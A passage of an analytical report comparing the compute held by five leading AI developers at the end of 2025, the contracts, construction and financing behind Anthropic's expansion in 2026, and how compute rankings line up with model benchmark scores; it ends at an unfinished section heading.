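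A count of chips by owner can also miss a change in who uses them. In a table of the largest data centres, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the site, and the compute moved from one frontier developer to another without any chip changing owner.

### What each developer used

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | OpenAI's median as a multiple |
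|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.46 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.75 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.83 |

*Compute use in December 2025, covering research, training and inference. Estimates from Epoch AI; the multiples are calculated from its medians.*

The five figures differ in quality because they come from different kinds of evidence, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. The estimate for OpenAI is converted from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that the company disclosed it had at the end of 2025. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100e and a megawatt of GB200s about 1,210, so the conversion depends heavily on how many newer chips OpenAI had. The model assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought whatever mix Nvidia was selling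 a few months earlier. It also includes a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts cover cooling and other overheads, which would mean OpenAI had less compute. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. Because OpenAI had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look small, Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. A total above 1 million H100e is plausible and has some independent support, since Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

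The estimate for DeepMind starts from Google's 5 million H100e, of which about 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were probably running. Google has said that roughly half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall, which gives 1.58 million H100e. These two percentages are the weakest inputs in the analysis, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere between one third and two thirds. The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs also relies on a guess that the lab received about half of Meta's running chips.

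SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because two sites in Memphis held nearly all its chips and SpaceX has published chip counts for them. Even so, the documentation gives 635,000 H100e (interval 587,000 to 787,000), while the announcement gives 615,000. The higher figure allows for the possibility that some of a new group of chips came into use before the end of the year.

### Which rankings remain open

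OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but DeepMind may well have had more compute. The order of DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory is also uncertain, because their intervals mostly overlap. SpaceXAI almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, because its upper limit of 787,000 H100e is below Anthropic's lower limit. It probably had less than Meta too, though their intervals overlap slightly.

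OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals also overlap, between 1.25 and 1.72 million, yet Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. Two intervals can overlap without putting their ranking in doubt if the same error would move both figures. For instance, if the model's estimate of how much compute Nvidia's chips provide per megawatt is too high, both companies' totals are too high, and correcting the error would leave OpenAI ahead. OpenAI had also raised about 50 percent more money than Anthropic.

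The size of that lead depends partly on which chips are counted. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips, which the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out. Amazon and Google do the same for Anthropic, but Anthropic pays for the chips and books the revenue, so its estimate includes them. If Microsoft's chips added 25 percent to OpenAI's total, near the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's would rise from 1.46 to about 1.8. But OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research, so they matter less to the pace of its progress.

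Based on the medians, four of the five developers had amounts of compute within a factor of 1.75 of one another. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula from the previous section converts that ratio into a delay of about five months, and OpenAI's ratio of 1.10 to DeepMind into less than one month. These gaps are small compared with the differences in what the parent companies own, and they fit rough parity better than an escape. But figures from a single date cannot distinguish parity from a stable lead. Epoch AI also chose only the largest American developers, so the figures leave out the smaller and Chinese developers that would be furthest behind on compute.

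### The rest of the world's compute

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 38 percent of the 16 million running worldwide if chips took three months to install. If installation took six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory also fall, which puts the five developers' share at about 47 percent. OpenAI used between 10 and 15 percent of the world total.

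Nobody has a full account of how the remaining chips were used. Epoch AI suggests they were used by smaller language model developers and companies that run freely downloadable models, and for image, video, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. In principle, frontier developers could take over much of this compute without any increase in chip production, but most of it isn't available on request. Long-term cloud contracts, typically for five years, tie up much of the capacity, so a developer may have to wait for a contract to end or pay the current user to leave.

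Companies that own chips can give their AI laboratories more compute faster by reassigning chips from other uses. On the medians above, if Google had kept serving its outside cloud customers and given DeepMind everything else, DeepMind would have had about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 1.3 times what OpenAI used. Meta could have brought its laboratory to about OpenAI's level with the chips it already had running. Both companies would have had to take chips from the systems that support their advertising businesses, which earn large returns, and that is probably why neither has done so. Still, the option gives them a reserve that OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

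Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also have reserves, mostly chips they rent out. Their choice of customers can narrow one gap between AI companies and widen another, as SpaceX's did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site has about 280,000 H100e. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would cut the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's from 1.46 to about 1.2, and raise the ratio of Anthropic's to SpaceXAI's from 1.9 to more than 4. Unclaimed compute can therefore help a follower catch up, but only if its owner prefers to sell to the follower.

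### Research and development alone

Total compute includes the chips used to serve customers, which do little to produce the next AI model. Compute for research and development (R&D) is more relevant to the growth models in the previous section. It covers experiments, training and the automated researchers that a company runs internally. OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute differently between R&D and serving customers, so the gap between them changes when only R&D compute is counted.

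OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Half of its 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000. OpenAI has around a billion users to serve. In 2024, when its products used less of its capacity, a larger share went to R&D.

For Anthropic, the best evidence is the prospectus for its planned share sale, which Tom's Hardware analyses in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the first half of 2025. After subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access could have cost, Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $1.20 billion, or about 52 percent, went to training, research and internal use. In the first half of 2026, it was at least $5.93 billion out of $8.95 billion, or about 66 percent.

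December 2025 falls between those two half-years. If 52 percent of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e went to R&D, it had about 620,000 for R&D, and OpenAI had 1.4 times as much. If the share was already 66 percent, Anthropic had about 790,000 and OpenAI had 1.1 times as much. Both ratios are below the 1.46 for total compute, so with compute growing fourfold a year, the delay falls from just over three months to between one and three.

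The example shows how far the gap could narrow, but it's too rough to measure the gap. It applies OpenAI's average for the year to a single month, and it treats shares of spending as shares of chips, though Anthropic may use more or less expensive chips for research than for serving customers. Anthropic's figure also includes ordinary internal use of its Claude models, some of which is unrelated to research.

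Spending can be a misleading measure of how many chips a company has. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute, 2.4 times Anthropic's $6.8 billion. Yet at the end of the year OpenAI had only 1.36 times as much power, even by its own account of Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so its spending for the full year would understate what it had by December. The prospectus supports this. If its $2.33 billion for the first half covers the same costs as the reported $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent almost twice as much in the second half. Anthropic also uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which tend to cost less than Nvidia's.

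Prices differ even for the same chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips before it installed any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. A buyer with that discount gets about 1.4 times as many chips for its money as one without it. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in R&D compute looks like a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 if analysts compare only spending, but estimates in H100 equivalents put it at 1.1 to 1.4.

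DeepMind may have had more R&D compute than either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 in a category it describes as mainly shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's total R&D expenses of $19 billion, of which about $8 billion paid for compute. Google gets much of its compute from its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit, so each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI infers from this, with little confidence, that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for R&D.

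### Utilisation, chip quality and allocation

Epoch AI counts a chip as used if a developer has access to it, whether or not the chip is busy. Chips can sit idle when software fails, a large training run stops for repairs, or customer demand drops at night. If one developer kept its chips working 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the first would get 1.5 times as much work from the same inventory, a difference as large as the measured gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. No public figures allow a comparison of how busy developers keep their chips.

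The conversion to H100e is also rough, especially for running finished models. Epoch AI bases it on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations and considers it most accurate for training, where calculation usually takes most of the time. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while capacity in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same H100e but different generations of chips could therefore support very different numbers of automated researchers.

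How a developer divides its compute between projects is even harder to observe. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its most advanced models, but the largest training run it disclosed the next year used 32,000. The rest may have run experiments, served other teams or stood idle. In the prospectus passages that Tom's Hardware quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it. Sharing compute this way would let Anthropic move chips quickly from serving customers to research. OpenAI could in theory double its R&D compute by turning away all its customers. Neither company could do this for long without another source of money, since both use customers' payments to help rent their chips.

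## Contracts and construction records: how fast compute can be bought or built

A developer that wants more compute within a year can rent chips that are already running or pay for new ones. Renting is quicker, but it only works if whoever has the chips is willing to give them up. New capacity adds to the total supply of compute but takes longer, because a site, a building and a large order of chips all have to be ready.

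### From a decision to running chips

A data centre first needs a site with electricity. Undeveloped land is a poor substitute for a site that already has permits and a large power connection, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In the United States, a new large connection often takes years. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Some developers generate their own power instead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) mentions a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators that Anthropic reportedly reached in September 2026.

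Construction also depends on skilled labour. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. According to The Indian Express, TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for electricians from other areas, although this made the project more expensive.

Meanwhile, chip makers work on the order. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers join them in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging limited production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. Once the chips ship, installation takes perhaps three to six months, the range used in the previous section. A very large order arrives in stages over a longer period.

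| Way of getting compute | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a finished site | Anthropic at Colossus 1 | Signed in May 2026, with delivery starting the same month |
| Fill an existing building | xAI at Colossus 1 | 122 days for the first 100,000 chips |
| Order capacity on long contracts | Anthropic's purchases | 12 to 18 months ahead |
| Build sites and buy chips for them | Anthropic's TPU programme | About 9 months from announcement to first racks, about 20 months to most of them |

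Colossus 1 is the best-known example of a fast build. In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, said it had installed 100,000 H100s there in 122 days, and it then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. These times leave out some of the slowest work, because xAI moved into an empty factory and ran gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid.

The last row of the table is closer to the position of a developer starting from nothing. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. By August 2026 the first racks of TPUs were arriving, and Epoch AI expected lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for those chips by summer 2027. Even this programme had a head start, because the companies building the data centres already controlled sites and power.

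Some projects stall before chip supply becomes the limit. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, agreed to supply Anthropic with about $41.3 billion of computing on Nvidia chips, of which $34.9 billion depended on Lambda leasing a building by a deadline. Lambda missed it, according to a November 2026 note by the analyst Nick Patience, and Anthropic may now cancel that part of the contract.

### Anthropic's search for compute

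Anthropic's attempt to catch up on compute in 2025 and 2026 is the best documented of any developer's. The company started behind OpenAI, partly by choice. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its future need for compute was a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. He also complained that some competitors took too much risk. In February 2026 he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, treats this remark as a sign that Anthropic had underestimated demand.

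The timing of Anthropic's orders explains much of its compute shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of its mid-2026 capacity in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.29 billion. Claude Code, its programming tool, had become so popular that Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices.

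Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports. Large cloud companies had long queues, so Anthropic also went to smaller ones and to former cryptocurrency miners, which already had land and power. It first looked for large sites, then considered sites of 200 megawatts and eventually some as small as 50, with batteries and gas to supplement the grid. It also began buying chips and cooling equipment directly so that data-centre operators could install them sooner.

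The quickest addition came in May 2026, when Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity, from its competitor SpaceX. Anthropic soon extended the deal to part of the nearby Colossus II. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into use. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

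Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The deal still grew, and by October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity, due in December. Three months at that rate would cost $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute from July to September 2026.

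Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that a party giving notice at the first opportunity could end one of the agreements for SpaceX capacity by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The initial periods of the agreements end in January and March. Renting compute this way can close a gap within weeks, but the owner can reopen it within months by ending the agreement.

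Most of Anthropic's other contracts are much harder to end.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About 161 | Five-year leases, with some capacity in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | 121 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to 121 | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
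| Amazon | At least 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 45 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to 45 | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About 41 | Into 2034 | If Lambda breaches or misses deadlines |

*Amounts and terms from Anthropic's October and November 2026 filings, as Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express report them.*

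Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum sum even if demand falls and it doesn't use the capacity. A competitor that waited for more certainty would avoid this risk but would receive its chips a year or more later.

The effort has produced rapid growth. Anthropic probably started 2026 with between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts. The 2 gigawatt figure comes from 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts during 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to people familiar with its plans, cited by The Indian Express. 22V Research also cites Broadcom as expecting 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

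Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's half-year accounts show a similar rate, with compute expense rising 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But growth in spending overstates growth in chips when a buyer pays more per chip. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.86 billion in compute spending went on short-term compute, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than comparable compute on long contracts.

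### How much of the total arrives soon

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because the company revised its prospectus several times. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft that listed at least $518 billion of spending across six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The first public version, on 26 October, left the total blank. MarketWatch added up the individual deals, some stated as minimums and others as maximums, and got a total of up to $807 billion. Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November. The amendment of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer.

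The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the $895.4 billion total in the November prospectus excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. But about $213.8 billion of the total might never fall due, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or because someone has the right to cancel.

A large total is also a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic will have next year. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, about 8 percent, falls due in the year to September 2027, and some of the rest runs to 2045. The $70.7 billion is roughly three times Anthropic's compute expense in the year to September 2026. If payments keep pace with deliveries, the existing contracts would roughly triple Anthropic's compute, and it would have to buy more to quadruple it.

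### Who pays for the chips

A young company usually can't pay for several gigawatts of equipment in advance. Anthropic has relied on lenders for the money and on suppliers' promises to cover part of the loss if it stops paying. Epoch AI examines how this worked for $34.5 billion of TPUs.

Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years. A company set up only for this deal borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so that the amount they have lent stays close to the value of the equipment they could seize.

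Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers any remaining loss on the guaranteed part, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | $ billion | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | Yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| A2 | 24.0 | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | 4.5 | No | 8.5% |

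The difference between the last two rates would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee could be saving at most that much on A2, because A2's lenders are also repaid before the holders of B and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone.

The arrangement for the buildings is similar. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

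Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, even though Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The $4.5 billion lent without a Broadcom guarantee supports this conclusion, because those lenders accepted the risk of an Anthropic default, but it was only 13 percent of the chip financing.

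Lenders became warier in autumn 2026. In December 2025 they had been lining up to fund data centres (Fortune, 2025). By 15 October 2026, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) was reporting growing fear and exasperation among them. Ten days later Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk has an interest in the matter, because his own company competes with many of those borrowers to rent out compute, but bond prices gave his claim some support. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding about 15 percent in November, according to Patience, who adds that Nscale still had to find the financing its contract with Anthropic depends on.

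Anthropic had no such difficulty. It raised $63 billion of debt in late October and $81.3 billion in its November share offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lenders seem to have become more selective. A developer with fast-growing revenue and a supplier willing to guarantee its debts can still borrow very large sums, while a smaller developer may pay far more or find no lender.

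Supplier guarantees therefore help some followers much more than others. Broadcom and Google supported Anthropic because they profit when more TPUs go into use. They have less reason to support a developer that buys few TPUs or looks unlikely to survive. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lose access to credit.

### Signs of scarcity

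*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Over the next three months the company paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term compute and still couldn't meet demand, which a shortage of money can't explain. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, blamed "a huge shortage of the power and labor" that data centres need.

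The premium on short contracts is a sign of scarcity, because customers would have little reason to pay it if longer contracts could deliver chips immediately. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second. Higher prices were not the only cause of the increase, since Anthropic's capacity was also growing faster than its revenue.

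Anthropic's contracts have also become longer. It signed for more than six years with Microsoft, more than seven with Google and ten with Amazon, compared with the usual five. It may partly want lower prices, but it would have less reason to commit now if it expected compute to be plentiful in 2030.

Developers have also limited how much customers can use their models. Whizy Kim (2026) reported in the newsletter Tech Brew that in April 2026 some heavy users were reaching their limits after only a few prompts and rearranging their working days around the hours when limits reset. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. This order would be expected if Anthropic had the least compute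 relative to demand. However, some of these limits came from the plans customers had chosen, and companies may use Claude for heavier work.

In October 2026 several outlets reported a more serious problem, that cloud companies were holding capacity back from a competitor. According to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a rival. A Ukrainian article, Сизов's *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (2026), traces the claim to a *Wall Street Journal* report on a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The later stories therefore repeat one report, which is based on Anthropic's own description of its position.

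Reuters quotes more cautious wording from a confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic warned that its business could suffer "if" suppliers curtailed, repriced or ended its access to compute. It also said the three cloud companies' interests might not fully match its own, since they are at once its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Companies routinely list such possibilities for investors, and listing one doesn't mean it has happened.

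Anthropic could also have failed to get all the computing it wanted without anyone singling it out, because Amazon and Microsoft had more orders than they could fill. The three companies had meanwhile agreed to sell it at least $276 billion of computing. They may still have given their own laboratories priority for the scarce capacity available in 2026 and sold Anthropic capacity for later years. The prospectus passages and the contract totals can't show whether they did.

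### Catching up within a year

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e and wants to match a rival with 1.75 million. These are close to the end-of-2025 estimates for Meta Superintelligence Labs and OpenAI. If the rival triples its compute in a year, it will have 5.25 million, so the developer must add 4.25 million to catch up. A tripling is realistic, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times what it reportedly spent in 2025.

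Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If that stock grows by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3 in a year, the range estimated in the earlier sections, they will sell another 32 to 46 million. Because of installation delays, only about 19 to 37 million will begin running during the year. The follower would need 11 to 22 percent of the chips that begin running. Adding the rival's 3.5 million would bring the two developers' combined share to 21 to 40 percent.

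This is physically possible, and the money might be available too. At about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the rate for Nvidia's GB200 chips, 4.25 million H100e need about 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic's lenders provided roughly $35 billion per gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for buildings. At those rates, the follower would need about $160 billion. Suppliers and lenders would pay most of it at first, and the follower would repay them over several years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers, which have the largest budgets, will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026.

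Delivery is harder, because much of the capacity a developer orders today will arrive only after 12 to 18 months. If everything arrived at 18 months and the rival kept growing at the same rate, the rival would have 9.1 million H100e by then, and the follower would need to order 8.1 million instead of 4.25 million. To meet the one-year deadline, the follower would have to find chips that are already running or take over other buyers' orders. It would need about 15 sites the size of Colossus 1.

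Anthropic's growth suggests how much compute a determined, well-funded buyer can add. If it grew from between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts to 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, and the new chips were as efficient as GB200s, it added about 1.8 to 2.5 million H100e. This is around half of what the follower needs, although Anthropic rented from a competitor, paid a premium and had placed many of its orders earlier.

The required growth rises quickly with the initial gap. In the next table, the rival's compute triples every year. The last column shows how long a follower would take to catch up if its compute quadrupled every year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending has been rising.

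| Rival's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Growth the follower needs to match it in one year | Time to match it at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 3.3-fold | 4 months |
| 1.46 | 4.4-fold | 1.3 years |
| 1.75 | 5.25-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2.83 | 8.5-fold | 3.6 years |

The last row is unrealistic because the follower's compute would have to grow about 150-fold in total. Epoch AI expects capital spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027. To keep compute growing fourfold a year after that, companies would have to more than double capital spending every year, according to a summary of its analysis by Clawdbytes (2026). Epoch AI thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it, but its rivals are trying to do the same.

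On these figures, a well-funded follower can close a gap of up to about a third within a year if it has already placed most of its orders and its rival no more than triples its compute. Larger gaps take longer unless the rival slows down, a company such as SpaceX rents out chips it could have used itself, or the follower's parent company moves chips from other work. Money alone is unlikely to close a 1.75-fold or larger gap within a year, because most of the capacity it buys will arrive after the year ends.

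## Comparisons of laboratories: whether more compute has meant better models

A developer that can't match a rival's compute within a year may still keep up if it can build equally good models with fewer chips. The five largest American developers allow a rough check on this, because they had unequal amounts of compute in December 2025 and all released major models in the next six months.

### Compute and scores side by side

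The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents almost four weeks of progress.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025, million H100e | Best model, January to June 2026 | Index score (90% interval) | Delay behind the record |
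|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Set a record |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Set a record |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Muse Spark (April) | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) | 4.6 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Grok 4.20 (February) | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | 3.0 months |

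*The delay is the time between the first model from any developer to score as high and the release of the model shown. Compute estimates and index scores come from Epoch AI; the delays are calculated from its release dates.*

The rankings by compute and by index score agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). Meta and SpaceXAI come fourth and fifth in both. The main difference is that Anthropic is third on compute but first on the index.

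Five developers are too few to prove much. If scores had nothing to do with compute, the two rankings would still agree at least this well 12 percent of the time, in 14 of the 120 possible orders. The correlation also depends on tiny differences in score. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and another edition of the index puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. Reversing those two models raises the correlation to 0.9. It would instead fall to 0.4 if Meta's laboratory had more compute than Anthropic, which is possible given the uncertainty in the estimates.

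The correlation also depends on the dates chosen. At the end of 2025, the order of the developers' best models was OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta, which gives a correlation of 0.9 with the same compute estimates.

### Leaders with less compute and followers with plenty

Anthropic started 2026 with less compute than OpenAI but repeatedly took or shared the lead that year. In February, its Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Artificial Analysis had not finished testing a new OpenAI model. In June, Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead on Epoch AI's index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the news site ProPakistani.

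These leads were small. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, against 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's index put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead at that time. It gave Opus 5 a score of 159, which a later edition raised to 161.6, a change larger than most of the gaps between the leaders. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis changes its set of tests, so scores from different months are not comparable.

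Anthropic's later leads are weaker evidence against a link with compute, because its compute spending was catching up with OpenAI's. In 2025, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for that year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, about 1.3 times as much.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, may have had more compute than OpenAI, yet its best score in the first half of 2026 was seven points lower, and none of its July releases beat that score. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but its best model released that year, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133 in April, while OpenAI's o3 scored 147 the same month.

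SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five, so its low score fits the ranking. But its case is also evidence against the idea that a large stock of chips is enough. In December 2025 it had about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI had a year earlier, and it ran one of the largest training runs of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels these figures speculative. On those estimates, GPT-5 used less than a seventh of the training compute, yet it scored three points higher. It came out a month after Grok 4.

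The order also depends on what people want from a model. Arena is a website where users vote between anonymous answers. In mid-November 2026, two Google models led its overall ranking, followed by one from Meta and one from Anthropic, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the same week's ranking for web interface programming, Anthropic had the top three models, Google's best came fourth, and OpenAI's best came fifth.

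### How often the lead changed

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to set a new record up to June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and none after GPT-4 led for 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but this counts every change of leading model, even when the company stayed the same. On the scores in Epoch AI's trend table, OpenAI released 12 of the 17 models, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. OpenAI replaced its own model eight times, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading company in the same index, but over a longer period.

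OpenAI held the record on about 80 percent of the days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, and each of its last three leads lasted six or seven months. This pattern falls between parity and a stable lead. Rivals regularly passed OpenAI, but before Claude Fable 5 they never stayed ahead for three months. Epoch AI counts a change of leader whenever a rival scores higher, however small the difference, so ignoring insignificant differences would lengthen several of the leads.

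### Evidence that compute helps

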